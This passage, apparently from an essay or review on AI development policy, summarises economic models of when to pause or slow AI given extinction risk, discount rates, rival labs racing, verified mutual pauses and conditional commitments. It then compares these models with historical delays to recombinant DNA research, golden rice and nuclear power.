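Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can study after they happen. His argument for real-world learning is convincing in such cases. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a test and change behaviour only once millions of people use it. But his planner needs a second period in which to apply the lesson, so the model gives little reason to launch an AI whose failure would be final. The model also doesn't cover whether small failures would reveal much about the final kind.

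Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. Some dangers may become visible only with both scale and time, such as a side effect that takes years to appear in a widely used product. Going slowly has option value because the firm can still stop at a low level if bad news arrives.

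The regulator in this model doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or what it wants, only that the firm cares less about harm, or gains more from success, than society does. The rule that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator sets each period based on the evidence so far. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap. A firm with these incentives would stay below the cap only if it had learned something worrying, in which case society would also want it to hold back.

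They also prove that this is the only such rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, if the number of possible scales is finite. That answers part of the worry that a temporary pause could become permanent, because the cap rises if the evidence is good. But the proof assumes that the regulator pursues society's interests, and much of the worry is about regulators who don't.

The rule still holds if people can also make a dangerous technology safe while they wait. In that version, the technology is harder to fix at a larger scale, which adds a reason to keep the scale low during safety work. The model doesn't determine where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal about the technology's benefits and dangers.

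### Adding a pause to a model of growth and extinction

Jones asks how long people should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In his simple model, they should stop when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. This multiple starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

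Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk, so people should stop when the multiple reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption is equally good, that takes 40 years and carries the one-in-three risk of extinction mentioned earlier. At a 2 percent yearly risk, people should never start. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster, people facing the 1 percent risk should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. Even infinite consumption would then make a year of life only about a sixth better than today.

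All of the growth and danger in this model arrive at once, so there is no launch date to choose and the discount rate cancels out. Jones's richer model follows consumption and population over time, but it allows only permanent deployment or none, as Tom Houlden explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online summary and extension of Jones's paper.

In one of Jones's examples, consumption becomes infinite but people's wellbeing has a ceiling, and AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If people discount their own future at 1 percent a year, they should accept a risk of up to 25 percent. The now-or-never formula gives the same result, because the shorter life is worth 50 discounted years and the longer one about 67. Jones's figures are useful as upper limits on the risk worth taking, but they can't show how much lower the limit should be if the same AI could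 be deployed more safely later.

Houlden first allows the economy to grow at 2 percent a year without AI, which gives people less reason to gamble because they will get richer anyway. In the case corresponding to Jones's 40 years, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31 to 14 percent. (The 37 differs from Jones's 40 because Houlden assumes that doublings become very slightly less valuable.)

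He then adds a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk. Safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improves expected welfare only if extra consumption keeps most of its value as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. At best, it raises the value of the future by about 3.3 percent. In the other cases, the pause does harm because it postpones growth.

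Jones's stopping rule depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, society would run AI for about 80 years under the rule if every doubling of consumption is equally good, but only about five if the value of extra consumption falls faster. A pause that makes each of those years safer prevents far more danger over 80 years than over five. The larger prize therefore makes the pause more valuable, though partly because people would take much more total risk to get it. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner find that even a planner who sees no ceiling on wellbeing, and so may accept the gamble, would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

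In the case where people can choose how long to pause, Houlden assumes that each year of pausing lowers the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. His results include a best pause of 5 years, which lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent, and one of 13 years, which lowers it to about 0.27 percent. Lower discount rates make the best pause longer. He originally concluded that a pause is worthwhile only if safety progress is fast and either the discount rate is low or extra consumption keeps its value.

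In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind those results. His program had found pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but not always the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in two more cases, and so under a wider range of assumptions than he first thought. The error affected only the choice of the best pause, not the six-month results.

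Houlden warns against taking any of his numbers literally. In his model, a pause always makes AI safer, although he adds that a real one would do so only if people invested in safety research. The model also leaves out the possibility of learning that AI is more or less dangerous than people thought. That possibility would give waiting an option value on top of the benefits he counts.

### What a discount rate does to the case for waiting

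Discounting is a serious objection to the claim that most of the prize survives a delay. Suppose the prize is so much better than ordinary life that the year spent waiting counts for little. At a discount rate ρ, delaying the launch by a year reduces its value by a fraction ρ. By the two-date inequality, waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about ρ, or roughly three percentage points at a 3 percent rate.

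The next table adds a background risk of 0.1 percent a year to each discount rate and assumes that safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year. The last column starts from a risk of 20 percent today.

| Discount rate | Risk a year's wait must remove | Tolerated risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 points | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 1.1 points | 9% | 7 years |
| 1.5% | 1.6 points | 13% | 4 years |
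| 3% | 3.1 points | 23% | none |

Discounting also removes most of the link between a larger prize and greater caution. Without discounting, the tolerated risk falls from about 7 percent for a prize that benefits only people now alive, who die at 0.76 percent a year, to 0.9 percent for one that goes almost entirely to later generations. With a 3 percent discount rate, it falls only from 26 to 23 percent. The value of both prizes then shrinks by more than 3 percent a year, so the difference in how long they could last hardly matters.

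The objection is much weaker if the prize does not dwarf ordinary life. Suppose a launch permanently raises the yearly value of life, and ignore background risk. The tolerated risk is then

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+r}\left(1-\frac{S}{V}\right).$$

At a 3 percent discount rate, this is about 20 percent if life becomes ten times as good, 11 percent if it becomes twice as good, and 3 percent if it becomes a sixth better, as in Jones's cautious case. People who discount heavily and expect modest benefits should therefore still demand a fairly safe launch. The results of Bostrom's discounted runs also depend on how good life becomes.

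Economists usually discount goods, partly because they expect later people to be richer and get less from each extra dollar. The rest of the discount, called pure time preference, gives less weight to a later person's wellbeing merely because that person lives later. The prize V already measures value rather than money, so the discount rate in the table should include only pure time preference.

Houlden notes that the United States has endorsed a discount rate of 2 percent for government projects and Britain 3.5 percent for a project's first 30 years. Applying these rates directly to V would count the effect of rising incomes twice. Official British guidance has attributed about 2 of the 3.5 points to rising incomes.

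### How to choose the rate

Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of saving in 1928, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The philosopher Derek Parfit developed the case against discounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing distance in time to distance in space. He noted that nobody thinks an injury matters less because it happens a thousand miles away. He also pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

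Parfit accepted that a later benefit can deserve less weight, because it may never happen or because the people who receive it may be better off. But he thought we should count these reasons separately, because they don't grow at a steady rate with time. Here, the chance that the benefit never happens is the background risk. When the British economist Nicholas Stern reviewed climate policy in 2006, he used a pure rate of only 0.1 percent, to allow for the possibility that humanity would not survive. This equals the background risk in the table, so someone who follows Ramsey, Parfit or Stern would use the top row.

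William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the first models of climate policy, objected to Stern's choice. He argued that discount rates should be consistent with observed interest rates and savings, which show how people actually trade the present against the future. Near-zero time preference implies that present generations should often save far more than they do, for descendants who will probably be richer. A government that invests in a low-return project also gives up higher-return projects that would have left those descendants better off. In his 2007 critique of Stern, Nordhaus used a pure rate of time preference of 1.5 percent and a stronger allowance for rising incomes, which he combined to match market returns.

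At a pure rate of 1.5 percent, a launch with a 10 percent risk is acceptable now, while one with a 20 percent risk should wait about four years. Observed behaviour therefore supports a shorter delay than Parfit's view does, but it doesn't support launching regardless of the risk. A pure rate of 3 percent would justify launching immediately at a 20 percent risk, but that is twice the rate Nordhaus used in 2007.

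His argument is strongest for choices between ordinary investments. If a dam returns less than the market, a government can invest the money elsewhere and compensate the people who would have used the dam. No investment could compensate later generations for extinction, because there would be nobody to receive the money. Interest rates also reflect how people weigh their own later years and perhaps their children's, but people who will live in 300 years don't take part in the market. On the other hand, governments act for present citizens, who might stop supporting a policy that required them to give up decades of better lives on purely philosophical grounds.

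Someone who is unsure which side is right should average the prize's value under each discount rate, not the rates themselves. Suppose a launch brings one unit of value a year for as long as civilization lasts. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the prize is worth 1,000 units without discounting and about 32 with a discount rate of 3 percent. A year's delay loses about one unit in either case. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected prize is 516 units and each year of delay loses about 0.2 percent of it, so this person should tolerate a risk of about 1.8 percent.

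That is close to the answer for someone who doesn't discount at all. The undiscounted prize dominates the average because it is so much larger. Some people will see this as a reason not to average this way. In the kind of moral parliament Bostrom suggests, the two sides might instead compromise anywhere between 0.9 and 23 percent.

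## Models of rivalry: waiting when others will not

The calculations so far assume that nobody else launches during the wait. If a rival does launch, the delay may not make the world any safer, and whoever waited could lose most of the prize.

### A rival in the two-date choice

Suppose that if one developer waits, a rival launches first with probability h. The rival's launch carries a risk p′, and if it succeeds, the developer that waited gets a share s of the prize. Waiting is then worth

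$$(1-h)(1-q)(V-D) + h(1-p')\,sV,$$

while launching now is still worth (1 − p)V. The first term is the two-date value of waiting times the chance that nobody else launches in the meantime.

Suppose launching now carries a 10 percent risk (p), launching later carries a 5 percent risk (q), and the delay loses 0.5 percent of the prize. The rival has a 20 percent chance of launching first (h) and, being less careful, runs a 15 percent risk (p′). Launching now is worth 0.90V. If the prize counts in full whoever wins it (s = 1), waiting is worth about 0.93V, so the world is better off if the developer waits. But if the developer keeps only 30 percent of the prize when the rival launches first (s = 0.3), waiting is worth about 0.81V to it, so it does better to launch now.

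Waiting is better for the world as long as the rival's chance of launching first is below about 48 percent, but for the developer the limit is about 7 percent. Nearly all of the prize survives the delay, so the world can postpone it, but each competitor may lose it to a rival by waiting. Making the prize more durable barely raises the developer's limit, which would increase by less than one percentage point even if the delay itself lost nothing.

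Rivalry can greatly raise the tolerated risk. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of launching each year, at the same risk the developer would face by then. If the rival launched first, the developer would lose 70 percent of the prize, which adds 7 percentage points to the developer's yearly loss rate. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety work that lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the developer's tolerated risk rises from 0.9 percent to about 40 percent.

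The world's own limit depends on how risky the rival's launch would be. If it would be no riskier than launching today, the world loses almost nothing by waiting, even if the rival is certain to go first. If it would carry a 50 percent risk, the limit falls from 48 to about 10 percent.

The share s can also express a moral or political judgment. A government that thinks a rival state's victory would make the future half as good for everyone would set s at 0.5, and its limit would be about 9 percent. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is partly of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that the winner of a race may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They add that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. If they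 are right, competitors are underestimating both s and the danger. But nobody has observed such a race, so their view of the winner's power is as much a judgment as Amodei's.

### Teams that win by cutting corners

The example treats the rival's speed and carelessness as fixed, but both may depend on what others do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculate how careless competitors become when they respond to one another. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

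A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The share s in the rival example is 1 − e.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is therefore

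$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

when μ is below en, and zero otherwise.

The next table applies this formula, and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, to a race with μ = 2, where the largest possible gap in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
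| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely with five teams than with two in all of these cases, and more likely when teams know something about capability than when they know nothing. More enmity also raises the risk, except between two teams that know nothing, which take every precaution at either level of enmity. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. However, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

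The finding about information does not always hold. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals who learn that their capabilities are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are close may start cutting corners. The paper also finds that, under most assumptions, a race is at least as dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

Because Armstrong and colleagues fix the payoffs at 1 and 0, the absolute size of the prize has no effect in their model, but how it is divided has a large effect. If five uninformed teams race with μ = 2, and the winner alone gets half of the prize while the other half benefits everyone, enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 20 percent. If the prize grows fivefold and the winner gets the whole increase, enmity rises to 0.9 and the risk to 56 percent. If the prize instead grows by a quarter and everyone shares the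 increase, the risk falls to zero.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because in the model teams choose once, can't react as the race unfolds, and can make their AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. In reality, even a developer with no rivals might not know how to make its AI safe.

### How far competitors go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that can watch each other. Both advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both have stopped, there is a yearly chance of a disaster that ends all profits, and that chance depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is.

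If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where a little more progress, while its rival makes none, would raise its profit by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The race continues at least until the point where a firm without a serious rival would have stopped.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit is its share of a prize that grows with its own technology. Multiplying the prize by a thousand leaves the stopping point unchanged, because it multiplies the profit from going on and the profit at stake by the same factor. The reward for being ahead has a much larger effect. With one set of illustrative numbers, the total risk of disaster by the stopping point is 22 percent if the firms always split the prize evenly, but 78 percent if a lead of one unit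 gives a firm 2.7 times its rival's share.

In another example, better technology lowers production costs, and a larger market makes firms stop improving the technology earlier. They already earn good margins, so a further cost cut adds proportionally less to the profits they could lose. A larger prize therefore slows this race if firms already have most of the prize, and speeds it up if they must go further or get ahead to win it.

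Stopping is safe in this model because the danger comes only from developing the technology. If the systems already running are dangerous, as Gan assumes, stopping leaves part of the danger in place.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. As the industry splits into more firms, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

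Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Suppose the prize is worth V to a firm, carrying on without AGI is worth half that, and any launch has a 60 percent risk of catastrophe. Launching is then worth 0.4V, so the firm would prefer that nobody launched. But if a rival will launch anyway and would leave the firm 30 percent of the prize, staying out is worth only 0.12V.

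The paper's abstract gives results for market size and resources, but none for a larger prize. In the invented example, multiplying every value by a thousand changes nothing, while a larger share for the loser weakens the reason to join. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Where few firms compete, they can also make it safer, because a firm can then put resources into both speed and precaution.

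In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Option value theory predicts that investors facing extreme uncertainty will wait, yet both countries are accelerating AI development while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a contest to move first. The option to wait is worth little to someone who expects a rival to keep going.

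### A contested prize and a shared one

Gan's racing model separates two reasons why labs go too fast when a catastrophe would ruin all of them. Each of the three labs has some value that it keeps no matter which one wins, and they also compete for a commercial prize. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's chance of winning, relative to a rival's, by 2.5.

Under a shared rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated danger by at least 0.25 percent. A racing lab demands 8.3 percent, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and because each month of delay lowers its chance of winning.

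| What drives the labs | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full race | 75% |
| Contest for the prize, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | 12% |
| Common rule | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. The risk rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four.

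A larger prize worsens this race only if the labs have to compete for the added value. Doubling the contested prize raises the reduction in danger that each lab demands from 8.3 to about 10.8 percent a month, which pushes research to the model's upper limit, with a risk of about 81 percent. Doubling the value that labs keep whoever wins lowers the reduction they demand to about 5.8 percent a month, and the risk falls to between 53 and 75 percent. Doubling both leaves the demanded reduction and the risk unchanged.

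Competing labs use part of the gain from better safety research to go faster, so risk falls less than it would at an unchanged pace. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent, whereas it would fall to 63 percent if the labs didn't speed up.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

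Given its other assumptions, the model shows that impatience and shared danger alone wouldn't make the labs put half their computing power into research, the share Gan assumes for full speed. It can't show that real labs race this hard, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that share.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which has supplied many of the estimates in this debate, published a proposal for slowing AI development in the United States. As Gan describes it, the proposal offers four options:

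- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a monthly cap on the existential risk from each company, with outside assessors judging the risk

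The project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next. If the leader stopped completely, its rival would take about a year to catch up, because the rival would have to make the remaining progress itself.

Gan asks whether a government could promise to limit both risk and delay. His risk limit allows the three leading companies a combined risk of just under 5 percent a month. His delay limit requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. It applies to every level because a rival could overtake at any point.

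Without safety research, the danger of just running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. To reduce that danger, the companies need to learn a lot about safety before they reach that model. In Gan's learn-first policy, they stop improving their models for a year and put all their computing power into safety research. They then follow the original development path a year late. Because their computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

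The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69 percent, which Gan calls the productivity bound, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first two and a half years. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unknown whether any policy can.

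A month of delay helps most at the start of Gan's scenario and does more harm than good after about month 16. Bostrom advises hurrying first and pausing late, but his model rests on different assumptions about learning. In one of Gan's comparisons, a 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. If stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts after nine months. It leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start, so pausing early adds little risk even under assumptions that favour a late pause.

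All of these results rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year that a rival needs to catch up. The project also judged that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and infers that each month of safety research cuts all later danger by 8.3 percent. He cites far lower estimates of the risk from forecasters, who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and from surveys of AI researchers, which have medians of 5 to 10 percent. The limits of 57 and 69 percent don't depend on the risk estimate, because he scales the ceiling along with the risk.

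They depend heavily on how fast safety research lowers the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes a fall of 8.3 percent a month, or about 64 percent a year. If the true figure were 10 percent a year, the rate in most of the examples so far, safety research would be only about a tenth as productive as he assumes, and neither his learn-first policy nor any other could keep both promises. Even at half the assumed productivity, companies that slowed down whenever they reached the ceiling would arrive 25 months late, more than double the delay the deadline allows. A government can't responsibly promise such a ceiling until someone has measured how much safety research reduces the danger and how well the findings carry over to stronger models.

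### Spending a lead

A developer that is well ahead can delay its launch to work on safety with little fear that a rival will launch first. Armstrong and colleagues find this behaviour in the version of their model where teams are fully informed. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to complete safety. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 percent when enmity is at its maximum and 40 percent when it is half that.

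How the leader uses the time matters as much as the length of the lead. In Gan's racing model, a shared rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months. If the labs just develop more slowly and keep 5 percent of their computing power on safety, the rule lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. The learn-first policy, with the same 12 months and the same assumed productivity, lowers it to 2 percent.

But using a one-year lead to wait reduces risk only slightly if safety improves slowly. If risk falls by a tenth each year, a 10 percent risk becomes 9 percent. Suppose the delay loses 0.1 percent of the prize, the rival's risk is 15 percent, and the developer keeps 30 percent of the prize if the rival gets there first. The developer should then wait only if the chance of the rival getting there first is below about 1.4 percent, and few developers could be that sure of their lead. For the world, the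 limit is about 15 percent. A developer that has used up its lead also has no time left to deal with dangers that appear later. A country's lead over a foreign rival doesn't protect one of its companies from another, so a company may need a domestic rule before it can use the national lead. Lifland's objection that the necessary slowdown is much longer than the American lead applies here too.

### Verified mutual pauses

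If a lead is too short, competitors can try to agree to wait. Whether the agreement would hold depends on how dangerous a launch is. In this example, two equally capable developers each value the prize at V if they win it and at 0.3V if the other does. If both wait, 0.5 percent of the prize is lost and the risk falls to 5 percent. The table gives the value to one developer.

| What happens | Risk today is 10% | Risk today is 50% |
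|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.61V | 0.61V |
| This developer launches alone | 0.90V | 0.50V |
| Both launch | 0.59V | 0.33V |
| The rival launches alone | 0.27V | 0.15V |

At a 10 percent risk, each developer does better by launching, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to wait needs penalties to hold. Above a risk of about 39 percent, a developer that trusts the other to wait also prefers to wait. At 50 percent, for example, it mainly needs reassurance that the other will wait. Fudenberg and Koh similarly distinguish a low-risk stage, when competition pushes firms to proceed, from a high-risk stage, when firms face a coordination problem.

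A larger prize can make an agreement to wait more stable, and so argue for more caution even among rivals, if everyone shares the addition. The loser then keeps a larger fraction of the total. At a 10 percent risk, honest waiting becomes the better choice once that fraction exceeds about 90 percent, which happens when the prize has grown about sevenfold through shared benefits alone. If the winner takes the whole addition, the temptation to break the agreement grows instead.

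Reassurance depends on how quickly each side would notice whether the other had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, although they would have stopped had they seen each other's decisions at once. With faster detection every race ends, but the firms overshoot the original stopping point. The shorter the delay, the less they overshoot. Both firms also race to disaster if each thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop.

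Inspectors may be able to provide some of this information. According to Gan, they can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but they have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. The easiest pause to verify is therefore one in which all computing power serves customers. In his scenario, people learn about safety at half the usual speed during such a pause, but at twice the usual speed if the pause moves research computing power to safety.

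Mutual pauses can also end badly. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's warning that an international agreement could leave a hardware overhang when it ends. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that hope for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful". His doubt is reasonable for a treaty that relies on promises alone, but weaker if both sides can check compliance and both think the risk is high.

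### Conditional commitments

Some developers say they would slow down if the others did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said so in January 2026, and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such a commitment requires a company to slow down only if its rivals do too, so it avoids the main danger of waiting alone.

The models disagree about how rivals would respond if one company slowed down first. According to UChicago Harris, a company that credibly commits to a slower, safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the number of labs. With two labs, the rival always slows. With three, the others slow only if the contested prize is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless, and with five it must be more than fifteen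 times as large. Otherwise they speed up. If one of three labs slows down a lot, the others do slow, but only part of the way. Slowing down first is therefore a more promising way to influence rivals in a race between two leaders than in a crowded industry.

Labs that promise to keep to the coordinated pace would also each gain by speeding up again. At that pace, another month of delay lowers the danger by 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent a racing lab would require before agreeing to wait. The promise therefore needs a law, a contract with penalties or some other way to bind the companies that make it.

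Better monitoring makes conditional promises easier to keep, but it can lead everyone to wait for someone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, faster detection can at first keep both firms from stopping early, because each would rather the other stop first. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. If a company will slow down only when every rival does, its most reckless rival can also keep it from slowing down.

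## What happened when technologies were held back

The models in the earlier sections depend on how much of the prize a delay loses and how fast waiting lowers the risk, and nobody has measured either for AI. Past delays give a rough idea of both. In the 1970s, biologists paused some genetic experiments for seven months. A rice engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency took more than twenty years to reach farmers, and several countries gave up nuclear power for a generation. In 2026, AI companies held back parts of their work for days, weeks or months.

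### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, while other work in the field continued. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

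The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions that depended on each experiment's risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded, so some experiments waited nearly two years.

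As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium. The field was small, and most of its researchers worked at universities on public grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. Commercial rivalry appeared within a few years. A Harvard group that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory to meet the containment rules. The start-up Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not restrict in the same way, and in 1978 it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

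Patients lost little from the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. People with diabetes used insulin from pigs and cattle until American regulators approved insulin made with recombinant DNA in 1982. Even if the moratorium and the later rules delayed the new insulin by two years, patients still got almost all of its benefits.

The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. In the late 1970s, American researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria under maximum containment and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The government began to relax its rules in 1979. Biologists learned how small the danger was from experiments they ran after the moratorium ended, which supports Gans's argument that people learn about harms through use. But the moratorium gave them time to agree on precautions that kept any failure inside the laboratory.

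### Golden rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children, mainly in poor countries. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, but a court there revoked the permits in April 2024. Opponents such as Greenpeace argued that its safety was unproven and that a more varied diet was a better remedy.

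The best-known estimate of the loss comes from *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), by Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman. They calculated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay. Their model includes the option value of waiting to learn more before approving a crop. In that model, the delay makes sense only if India's government thought approval carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

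The number of life-years depends on how many people would have eaten the rice and how much it would have helped them. Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim (2006), in *Potential Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Golden Rice*, estimated that India was losing 2.3 million healthy life-years annually to vitamin A deficiency, and that golden rice would save between 200,000 and 1.4 million of them. Wesseler and Zilberman's total averages 140,000 a year, which is below that range, so their estimate of the benefit is fairly cautious.

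Their explanation of the delay is easier to dispute. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue in *Disembedding Grain* (2016) that activists did little to hold golden rice back, because the crop wasn't ready. The version announced in 2000 made too little beta-carotene to help much. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005, and breeders then struggled for years to combine it with good yields. Supporters of the crop reply that regulation slowed the breeding, since every field trial needed a permit. Activists also destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. Both explanations are probably partly true, in which case opposition and regulation caused only part of the loss.

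Much of that loss is permanent, because a permit in 2021 cannot help a child who died in 2005. Later children can still benefit, though less than earlier ones would have. Philippine surveys found the deficiency in about 40 percent of young children in 2003 but only 15 percent in 2008, as other remedies such as vitamin capsules became available. If another remedy solves part of the problem during a delay, waiting does less harm, but the technology is also worth less when it arrives.

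Delaying golden rice did very little to improve safety. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States reviewed it in 2017 and 2018 and found no safety concerns, so there seems to have been hardly any risk for the delay to remove. Farmers could also have stopped planting the rice if a problem had appeared. Golden rice therefore meets almost none of the conditions for patience, and it shows the harm a delay does when people apply the case for caution to such a technology.

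### Nuclear power

Nuclear power was held back for much longer and for more reasons. Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf, then voted in 1978, by about one percentage point, not to switch it on. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power faster after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012.

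Public fear and government policy explain only part of this. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. Safety rules caused some of the rise in costs, but researchers disagree about how much.

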